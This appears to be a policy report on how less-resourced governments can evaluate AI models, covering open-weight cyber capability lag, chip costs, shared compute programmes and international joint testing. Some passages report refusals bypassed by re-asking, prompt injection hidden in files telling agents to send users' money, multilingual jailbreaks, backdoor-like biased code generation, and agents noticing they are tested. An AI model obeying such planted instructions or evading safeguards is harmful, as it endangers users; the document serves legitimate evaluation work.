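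AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on 70 short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has few such networks. It probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune its tools to them, and it warns against applying the result to other abilities. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

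It is unclear whether the lag has continued to shrink. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, though on a different index from AISI's. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that the leading open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on a general index. His comparison covers only models that the public can use, so the lag behind restricted models could be longer.

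### Does a test of a trailing model tell a government enough?

The ministry learns more if an open-weight model succeeds than if it fails. If the model completes the attack route through the copy of the electricity network, officials can start closing the weaknesses at once. The leading closed models can very likely complete the route too, and criminals can already download the model that succeeded. If the open-weight model fails, the ministry still does not know whether a leading closed model would succeed.

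A joint test in July shows how much the ministry could miss. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared that model with the strongest closed models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. One benchmark asked the models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. A government that had tested only Kimi K3 could have concluded that AI was not yet capable of this kind of attack.

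The same model did finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models. The simulation had no human defenders, but even one success is a useful warning for a government whose networks are small and poorly defended.

AI abilities do not always improve steadily, so officials cannot reliably correct for the lag by assuming that the leading model is about six months better. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

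It is even harder to draw conclusions about safeguards and tendencies. A test of GLM-5.3 cannot show how well the classifiers around Anthropic's Fable 5 work, or whether Fable 5 follows instructions more reliably. The ministry would learn more about both from a paid Fable 5 account, even without white-box access.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A government that has only open-weight models gets no such head start, because it can't begin testing a model until the day of release, when criminals can also begin using it.

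### How many chips does it take?

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so the number of chips is:

1,000 GB ÷ 141 GB = 7.1, which rounds up to eight

Eight chips have 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for working memory. Most of this holds the model's record of the text it has processed. The record grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous runs, so long agent tests may need more than eight chips. The table shows the same calculation for some real models.

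| Model | Parameters | Weights at one byte each | Fewest 141 GB chips | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 8 | 28 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 3 | 18 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 235 GB | 2 | 47 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | about 120 GB | 1 | about 21 GB |

Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink a trillion-parameter model to 500 GB, which would need four chips. But the compressed copy may behave differently from the original, so the tester has to check it against known results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips and checked its setup by reproducing one of the developer's published scores.

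Chip prices vary with the seller, the length of the contract and demand. If an H200 costs $4 an hour to rent or $40,000 to buy, eight cost $32 an hour or $320,000. A week of continuous testing would cost about $5,400 in rent. Buying would pay off only after 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months of constant use, and the cost of electricity, networking and technicians would delay that further. An institute that tests a few models a year should therefore rent, unless its data has to stay on its own machines.

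A smaller open-weight model costs much less to run but is further behind the frontier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would fit on one chip, at $4 an hour. It scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, and 158.2 for the closed GPT-5.5 from the same month. Its score is close to that of o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025. A ministry that used gpt-oss-120b in the spring of 2026 would have been studying abilities that closed models had more than a year earlier. Newer small models can narrow this gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

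Fine-tuning can take much more hardware than running the model. A common way of retraining every parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a trillion-parameter model, which would fill 114 H200s. Lighter methods train only a small set of added parameters, so they need far less additional memory. They are probably enough for many safety tests, including attempts to remove refusals.

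Testers who need only the model's answers do not need their own hardware, because cloud companies sell access to open-weight models by the token. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for closed models. But testers who use these services lose some of the main benefits of having the weights, because their data goes to an outside host, which normally does not show them the activations.

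### White-box access over the internet

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers examine the internal workings of large open-weight models without owning chips. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the project with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, whose H200 and A40 chips run the models. The National Science Foundation pays for the computing, and researchers use it for free.

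Software called NNsight makes this possible. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an extension of PyTorch, a standard tool for building AI models. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop, specifying which internal values to record or change. NNsight sends the program to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model already in memory. Many people can share that copy, and some experiments last only a fraction of a second. The ministry could run its probe experiment this way on a model that NDIF hosts.

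NDIF's publicly funded computing is for researchers and educators with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to its FAQ, although *Get Started* offers a free key and describes all the models as open for public use. A researcher in Nairobi would therefore need an American partner. NNsight is available worldwide, but anyone who uses it without NDIF has to supply their own chips.

The choice of models is another limit. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024, and the small gpt-oss-20B. The service also hosts versions of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. These models are good enough for developing methods and training researchers, but they reveal little about what the best models of late 2026 can do. Data used in the experiments also goes to Illinois, so NDIF would not solve the ministry's problem with its grid drawings.

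### The dispute over openness in Africa

Supporters of open models argue that these models let African researchers take part in AI safety without waiting for an invitation. Researchers can look for faults the developer missed, adapt models to local languages and have some say in what counts as acceptable behaviour. According to a Brookings essay, Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, said his requests for access to models had met with scepticism. He would not need to request access to a model he could download.

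The essay accepts these benefits but doubts that many Africans can use them. It cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, in which only 1% had a graphics processor on site and 4% paid for one in the cloud. The rest used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Most of those who paid could afford about $1,000 a month, enough to rent eight H200s for 31 hours at the assumed price. Sub-Saharan Africa also averages 87 power cuts a year, compared with one in North America. Local power cuts matter less to people who rent chips abroad, but they still need reliable internet.

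The essay also objects that open access leaves people dependent on developers, who alone decide what to share. It gives OpenAI and the French company Mistral as examples of firms that became less open. The objection is stronger for services that the developer runs, which the essay includes in its definition of "open-access AI", than for downloadable models. But a developer of downloadable models can still stop publishing new ones, and the copies that people already have would then fall further behind each month.

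The case against open weights is that criminals can keep their copies too. AISI notes that developers also can no longer monitor how people use the model. Refusals offer little protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

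Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. This objection is particularly serious for African hospitals with no security staff.

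An African government has little influence over this trade-off. If it banned open-weight models, attackers could still download them in another country, and its own researchers would lose a way to study the threat. It has good reason to use the models that exist, even if it would prefer developers to withhold the most dangerous ones. The Brookings essay suggests that researchers pool their computing power and specialise in tests that others cannot do well, such as those in African languages. Doing so might also persuade developers of closed models to give these researchers access.

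### Dependence on Chinese developers

Countries that rely on open-weight models to reduce their dependence on American companies will often end up using Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for such models. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American model of its kind. It scored below the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on a test of coding agents, according to The Indian Express' *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play*.

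China's government has less control over a downloaded model than the United States has over a closed American one. It cannot switch off a copy on a Kenyan server, and if that server is cut off from the internet, the developer cannot see what users ask. But the government can influence the model before release, because Chinese developers have to follow its laws and content rules. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more weights, says that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others. A tester could check this by sending coding requests that differ only in the user's stated country or employer, then counting the flaws in the answers. It would be much harder, even with the weights, to rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only after an unusual phrase.

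The supply of new open-weight models also depends on decisions in China. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch AI's data list Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. If other Chinese developers also withheld the weights of their best models, governments without special access would have to use weaker ones. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, almost twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

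## What do shared and subsidised computing programmes provide?

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India all subsidise AI computing for researchers and companies. The American and British programmes accept only domestic projects, and programmes for poorer countries are much smaller or exist mainly as proposals. Eight chips are enough to run one of the largest open-weight models, so even a modest award would let an institute start testing.

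Most programmes ration their chips in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

### What 64 chips would cost

Suppose a group of small countries rents 64 chips for a year to test AI models:

64 chips × 8,760 hours = 560,640 GPU-hours

The rent is about $1.7 million at $3 an hour, and it is $2.24 million at $4, the price assumed earlier for an Nvidia H200. These figures exclude staff, storage and the machines that agents work on.

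The price could change a lot before the group signs a contract. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months earlier in 2026. At $6 an hour instead of $4, the year would cost $3.36 million. The article also reports that the cloud company CoreWeave lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three, which would commit the group to $6.7 million at $4 an hour. A start-up that had signed for chips had to wait another three months because a bigger customer offered three times the price. The article's author works for io.net, which sells pooled GPU time and benefits if readers think the ordinary market works badly. But the CNAS warning about scarce chips is consistent with the article's account.

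The 64 chips could hold eight copies of a model with one trillion parameters, each on eight H200s. Assuming each copy processes 5,000 tokens a second, the pool could process 1.26 trillion tokens a year, and the hypothetical 200-task evaluation, which uses three billion tokens, would take about 21 hours. The actual speed would depend on the model, the software and the length of the text.

The cost per token depends on how busy the chips are:

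| Share of the year in use | Cost per million tokens at $4 an hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | $1.78 |
| 25% | $7.11 |
| 5% | $36 |

At a quarter of full use, the pool costs about as much as the closed model in the earlier example, at $7.20 per million tokens. A hosted open-weight model can cost less per token than even a fully used pool. AISI's run with GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per million tokens.

The pool is more useful for white-box tests, retraining and work with confidential data. Retraining every parameter of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 6,480 GB of memory, and the 64 chips have 9,024 GB. A trillion-parameter model would need more than they have.

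### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming a permanent programme, according to Government Executive (2026). US Congress' *CREATE AI Act*, a Senate bill, would write NAIRR into law.

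According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the federally supported systems included 1,360 H100-generation chips, about 900 older A100s and several hundred V100s in January 2026. These figures are for whole systems, and NAIRR users may get only part of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that two systems in the early pilot were only partly available to NAIRR users.

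The hardware in a shared programme can change quickly. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the pilot's initial machines had the computing power of roughly 5,000 H100s. Much of that came from Summit, a supercomputer built in 2018, which was no longer on the pilot's list of machines by January 2026. Even at the start, projects received only about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is a computer with several chips), a small fraction of what the machines could supply in a year.

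Companies also supply some of the NAIRR Pilot's computing. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100 hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is enough to run 114 chips for a year. But the January 2026 list marks the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service as "On Pause", so a researcher who had planned a long series of tests on one of them would have needed another supplier.

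Users must work through an eligible US-based organisation, though most resources do not require American citizenship. They must publish their results openly and use their award within 12 months. Applications are at most three pages long. Reviewers meet about once a month, applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up an account takes another one to three weeks. This is too slow for a team that wants to test a new model within a week of its release, unless the team already has an award. Applicants to a newer scheme for small projects get an answer within two weeks.

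NAIRR supports safety research. Its priorities include the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, and its suggested uses include testing existing models. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR machines to study whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. NDIF, the service for examining large models over the internet, also uses NAIRR resources. But safety projects compete with projects in medicine, farming and other sciences, and the application rules set no separate quota for safety.

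Every supplier, including Anthropic and OpenAI, is represented on the committee that matches projects to machines. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the companies. This could help independent testers, since a team could plan a critical study of a company's model without telling the company in advance.

NAIRR Pilot slides from 2025 report more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF is now paying $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a website, train users and coordinate the suppliers. A shared system needs a budget for people as well as chips, and this centre costs $7 million a year.

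### The British programme

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has more modern chips than the American programme, and its computing time is free. Its two established machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A third, Zenith, also in Cambridge, entered early access in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. Zenith is apparently the AMD-powered machine for which the government announced £36 million in January, as reported in insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

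The government has promised at least 20 times as much AIRR capacity by 2030, but this will not help anyone who needs to run a test before the new chips are installed.

Awards vary greatly in size. UKRI, the public research funder, gives first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours, which would run eight chips for 52 days and cost $40,000 at $4 an hour. Larger projects could apply for between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours under the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. The 64-chip pool would have fitted within one large British award. But all AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, so the group of small countries could not have applied for its own pool.

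Demand from companies is much larger than the supply. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which supports start-ups, offers selected companies up to a million GPU-hours each. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), the fund received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours if every chip ran all year. Companies tend to ask for more computing when it is free, so these requests exceed what they would pay for. The fund responded by doubling the computing available to its start-ups.

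Unlike NAIRR, the British programme makes special provision for a government testing body. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing across AIRR and the country's programme for its largest supercomputers. That sum is the value of the whole infrastructure, and AISI does not say how many hours it can use. The arrangement goes back to the planning of Isambard-AI, when a workshop slide from STFC (2024), a British research council, listed the safety institute separately from the machine's other users.

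Outside safety researchers can apply to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by AISI for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK government announced grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million in Amazon cloud computing credits that are only for safety research. At $1.30 to the pound and $4 per GPU-hour, £5 million in credits would buy about 1.6 million GPU-hours.

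### Europe and India

Only one of the two parts of the European Union's programme is in use. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, is setting up 19 AI Factories, centres that combine supercomputers with technical support. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) adds that 13 smaller "antennas" will work with them to offer free support to start-ups and small companies. One factory is at the site of Finland's LUMI supercomputer.

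The planned AI gigafactories would be much larger, with enough computing power to train frontier models. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Public authorities would also be allowed to use them, so a safety institute could in principle get computing time.

No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC invited bids on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 November. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* said that decisions would come in early 2027 and construction would start later that year. EuroHPC has since extended the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, so decisions and construction may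 also be delayed. The EU's AI Office has enforcement powers to use in the meantime and will have to find its computing elsewhere.

Connerly puts India's commitment to AI, including shared computing and training, at $1.3 billion. In late 2025 the Indian government said its IndiaAI Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs available to users at a subsidised price of about ₹65 an hour, or roughly 70 US cents. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $400,000 for a year, although not all of the scheme's chips match an H200.

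| Programme | Capacity | Price to approved users | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | 1,360 H100-class chips and older ones (January 2026) | Free | Researchers and teachers in the US |
| UK: AIRR | 6,472 chips in two machines, plus Zenith | Free | Researchers and companies in the UK |
| EU: AI Factories | 19 centres, some still being set up | Free support | Start-ups and small companies |
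| EU: AI gigafactories | None yet | Not set | Companies, researchers and public authorities |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips (late 2025) | About ₹65 an hour | Researchers, companies and public bodies in India |

India has the largest number of chips in the table but, like South Korea, is still short of specialists to test models.

### Programmes for poorer countries

Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025) reports on a June 2025 panel discussion at which Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute, said that Brazil had 1% of the world's data centres and only 0.2% of its computing power. He proposed a "Gavi for AI". Gavi is an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000 and now accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year. Steibel said that one group at Gavi raises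 and accounts for the money, another decides what to buy and a third decides how to distribute it.

A joint buyer of computing could negotiate better prices than each country could alone, sign the long contracts that cloud companies prefer, and divide the hours among its members. The comparison with vaccines is limited because vaccine makers have a separate market in poor countries, where they can charge less without losing sales in rich ones. A supplier that sells a chip-hour cheaply to Kenya cannot sell that hour to an American AI company, so a large discount costs the supplier more. An OpenAI official argued on the panel that everyone needs more computing, including rich countries.

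At the same event, a Canadian official described a $10 million commitment from Canada's development research agency, together with the British foreign ministry, to an "equal compute network". At $4 an hour per chip, the full amount would rent 285 chips for a year, though some of it will presumably go to staff and training.

Private companies and foreign governments have announced larger projects in Africa. Cassava Technologies, an African company, said in 2025 that it would install about 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa before expanding to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Cassava sells computing time, so African researchers would have a data centre closer to them but would still have to pay to run tests. Italy and the UN Development Programme opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome the same year to connect African organisations with investors, training and computing. An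 African safety institute could benefit from either project, but both are mainly about economic development.

Company credits are quicker to arrange than a data centre but easier to withdraw, as the paused offers to NAIRR show. They also work only with the cloud company that issued them, so a tester who builds software around that company's services may have to rebuild it when the credits run out.

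At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China was offering the Global South a package of infrastructure and training while seeking more influence over AI rules, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). It had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization a year earlier to host such cooperation. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that his country was ready to develop AI with China and others. He also warned against regulating AI before countries have had a chance to use it. A government that shares his view may accept the computing and use little of it for safety tests. Governments can also get hardware through the American programme to promote chip exports, but they have to buy it.

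India could also supply computing to other countries. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed a shared public infrastructure for AI, with India's national supercomputers as its first hub. The hub would give partner countries computing credits, host multilingual models and train government teams. The paper also proposed that Global Majority countries lead a review of the benefits and harms of AI systems already in use there, which would require local investigators more than chips.

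### Who would get the chips first?

A multinational computing pool needs rules on who can join, what each member pays and who goes first when demand exceeds capacity. Speakers at the Duke University meeting that Connerly describes supported pooling but warned that the largest contributors could come to control the system.

Suppose ten countries share the 64 chips. If they divide the year equally, each gets the whole pool for 36 or 37 days. If one country pays 60% of the cost and time is allocated in proportion to payment, each of the other nine gets about 16 days. That may still be enough for several large evaluations. Scheduling is harder to settle, because when a developer releases a powerful open-weight model, all ten countries may want to test it in the same week.

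They could avoid some of this conflict by agreeing in advance on a common set of tests. One team could run these once and send everyone the results, freeing time for tests of local languages and infrastructure. They could also agree to reserve a few chips for emergencies. Reserving eight chips at $4 per chip per hour would cost about $280,000 a year, even if no emergency occurred.

### The UN proposals

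The United Nations has considered a larger version of the same idea. In September 2024, the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments and companies could contribute money or computing to the fund, which would direct it to countries that lack the means to use AI. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries.

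Guterres proposed a fund as one of his financing options in 2025. In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions for skills, data and affordable computing. That is about 0.4% of what Goldman Sachs expected the five large American cloud companies to spend in 2026.

The General Assembly moved faster on advice and discussion, which are much cheaper. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel can advise governments on the evidence and the Dialogue lets them discuss it, but neither has chips to distribute. On 1 July 2026 the panel warned that the rapid spread of AI could worsen inequality between countries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

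### Idle and ageing chips

Free computing is of little use to an institute without staff who can use it. In a survey in Stanford's 2025 *AI Index*, which Voltage Park cites, organisations' most common obstacles to adopting responsible AI measures were gaps in knowledge and training (51%) and limited resources or budgets (45%). The survey covered organisations in general, so it does not show which problem is worse for safety institutes, but it suggests that programmes should fund training as well as computing.

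TechRadar cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters in which the average GPU was in use only 5% of the time. Companies often rent enough chips for their busiest day and keep them in case they need them later. A public pool with a queue should keep its chips in use more of the time, and the British applications suggest a queue would form in Britain. A small country with three evaluators might have no queue at all. It could avoid paying for idle time by renting chips for particular tests, or by joining a pool whose other members use the spare hours.

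Waiting for an electricity supply can delay a local data centre for years. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time needed to get electricity to a site was the most important factor in where companies choose to build, ahead of energy prices and tax incentives. A country with a weak grid could therefore offer generous tax breaks and still fail to attract a data centre. It can get computing sooner by renting it abroad, but then it has to send its data there.

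AI chips lose value quickly. Buying 64 H200s for $2.56 million would cost less than renting them for three years of constant use. But after three years, larger models may need more memory than the chips have, and newer chips may do the same work with less electricity. The old chips would still be useful for training staff and testing small models. Renting lets a group change chips more easily, but exposes it to rising prices.

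Subsidies can also serve industry more than testing. A single British start-up can receive up to a million GPU-hours, a hundred times the limit for a first-time research user. Governments have good economic reasons to support start-ups, and some start-ups build security tools, but most have little reason to publish a critical evaluation of a model they depend on. A general programme to expand computing may therefore give testers low priority. A government that wants more testing can reserve hours for it, as the UK does for AISI, or offer separate credits, as the Alignment Project does.

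### Should a poor country spend money on this?

In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), David Grigorian of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, argues against spending heavily to catch up in AI. He points out that many developing countries already have high public debt and little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that governments often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. He recommends better governance and conditions in which businesses can use existing AI productively.

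The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about incentives for data centres. One of its examples is a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. Such deals may attract investment, but too many of them can leave the public with much of the financial risk and companies with much of the return. Countries may also undercut one another. If Carnegie's model is right that tax incentives are secondary, some governments will give up revenue for data centres that would have come anyway, or that will not come at all.

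Cheaper measures may help more people. The Center for Global Development suggests offering chatbots by text message, because 63% of Africans owned a mobile phone in 2023 but only 37% used the internet. The main obstacle is the price telephone companies charge for texts. One text message can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent over mobile data. Without buying chips, a regulator could give poor households access to AI by lowering this price.

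Supporters of shared computing reply that countries that only use AI remain dependent on other people's decisions. Connerly writes that the Global South has historically had to catch up with technologies developed elsewhere, and that countries without a role in building and overseeing AI will have to react to standards set by others. *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, an Arab News opinion article, argues that developing countries should innovate together because they face similar diseases and climate risks and have relatively cheap technical talent. Sharing would lower each country's costs but would not remove the debt problem Grigorian describes.

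His argument is strongest against building large data centres to compete with American and Chinese companies. It is weaker against a small testing budget, because the adoption he recommends would create more systems to test and because testing needs far less computing. The test of a health service in Malawi, for example, would use only about $11 of tokens.

The 64-chip pool falls between these cases. At $4 per chip-hour, it would cost $2.24 million a year, or $224,000 each if ten countries shared it. The full amount would employ about 45 specialists at $50,000 a year each. A country with no evaluators would probably do better to start by hiring a few and giving them a budget for tokens. It could join a pool later, once its staff had tests that they could not run through a paid account.

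## Can countries share tests and results instead of chips?

Countries can share most of the work of testing AI models. They can translate tests together, divide the scoring among their specialists and share the results, as members of the network of AI safety institutes did in 2025. But this cooperation doesn't give them access to a closed model if the developer or its home government refuses. More ambitious proposals therefore aim to guarantee access or to build a model that several states own.

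| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | If the developer's home government refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercises | Lead institutes and some other members | Members, mainly in staff time | Members, then the public | Open-weight models remain available |
| Recognition of results | One institute | Its government | Governments it chooses to inform | There may be no new results to recognise |
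| Regional institute | A joint staff | Member countries or donors | Member countries | It can test only models it can buy or download |
| Shared tools and contracts | Each country | Each country | Each country | The tools still work, but the supplier may stop |
| Priority for allies | Allied institutes | Allied governments | Allied governments | Access ends |
| Access by treaty | Institutes named in the treaty | Treaty members | Treaty members | It breaks the treaty, perhaps without penalty |
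| Embedded evaluators | Independent organisations | Companies or outside funders | Depends on the agreement | It could exclude foreign evaluators |
| Multinational laboratory | The laboratory and its owners | Member states | Member states | The laboratory has its own model, but may need American chips |

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a small testing pilot in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes it as a proof of concept. Singapore then led a larger exercise on whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

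The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They translated the prompts into nine other languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Singapore ran the models and sent the answers to the other institutes, whose staff judged whether each answer was acceptable. A third AI model also graded the answers, so the institutes could compare its grades with those of their staff.

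Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language came within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes gave a warning but then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still have to check an automatic grader's results, particularly in cases like these.

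The exercise needed very little compute. Two models answering 699 prompts in ten languages produce 13,980 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 14 million tokens, which would cost about $100 at the earlier price of $7.20 per million. Translators and reviewers were harder to find. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and the published results come from a single run in each language.

### Testing agents

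The next exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools so they could not harm anyone. In one task, an agent was told to find a fake passport. In others, it was told to read a harmless-looking file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

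On average, a large closed model passed 46% of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model passed 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, by refusing a harmless task or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent was dangerous.

Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, the agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that received only the automatic scores for these languages could be badly misled.

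Seah and colleagues present the exercise as a study of methods, and the samples are too small to support many conclusions beyond methods. A difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and each model had one run per language. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation.

### Who learned to run the tests?

Kenya contributed ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. Some other members ran models themselves. France tested one on its own machines, South Korea compared models of different sizes, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

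Adan and colleagues propose that in future exercises each participant should lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models. Participants could also publish separately and keep using the tools they had helped to build. Testing two models on Kenya's ten tasks would have cost only $144, even at a million tokens a run. The records do not show whether Kenya asked to run these tests.

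The other members ran the agent exercise without the United States, so joint testing is possible without the leading AI power, at least when the models are already public. The exercises don't show whether this is also true of restricted models, because nobody has yet tried to test one this way.

### Accepting another institute's results

Under mutual recognition, a country would treat a test by another country's institute as if it had run the test itself. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could provide common rules for testing, but using the same methods does not oblige anyone to accept the results.

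The youth group Encode has proposed a simpler arrangement in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues). Safety institutes in richer countries would send their full evaluation reports to governments in the Global South before a model is deployed, when the recipients could still ask for changes. The richer countries would pay. However, an institute could send only what its agreement with the developer allowed, and it would have nothing to send if it had not received the model.

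Recognition would save the hypothetical energy ministry part of its work. Suppose 25 of its 40 tasks involve ordinary office software that AISI has already tested, and 15 involve equipment found only in the national grid. The ministry could accept AISI's results for the 25 and run the other 15 itself. This would cut its token use from 4.72 billion to 1.77 billion and its cost from about $34,000 to about $12,700.

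To do this safely, the ministry would need to know which version of the model AISI tested, with which safeguards, and how many tokens each attempt could use. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) makes the same general point.

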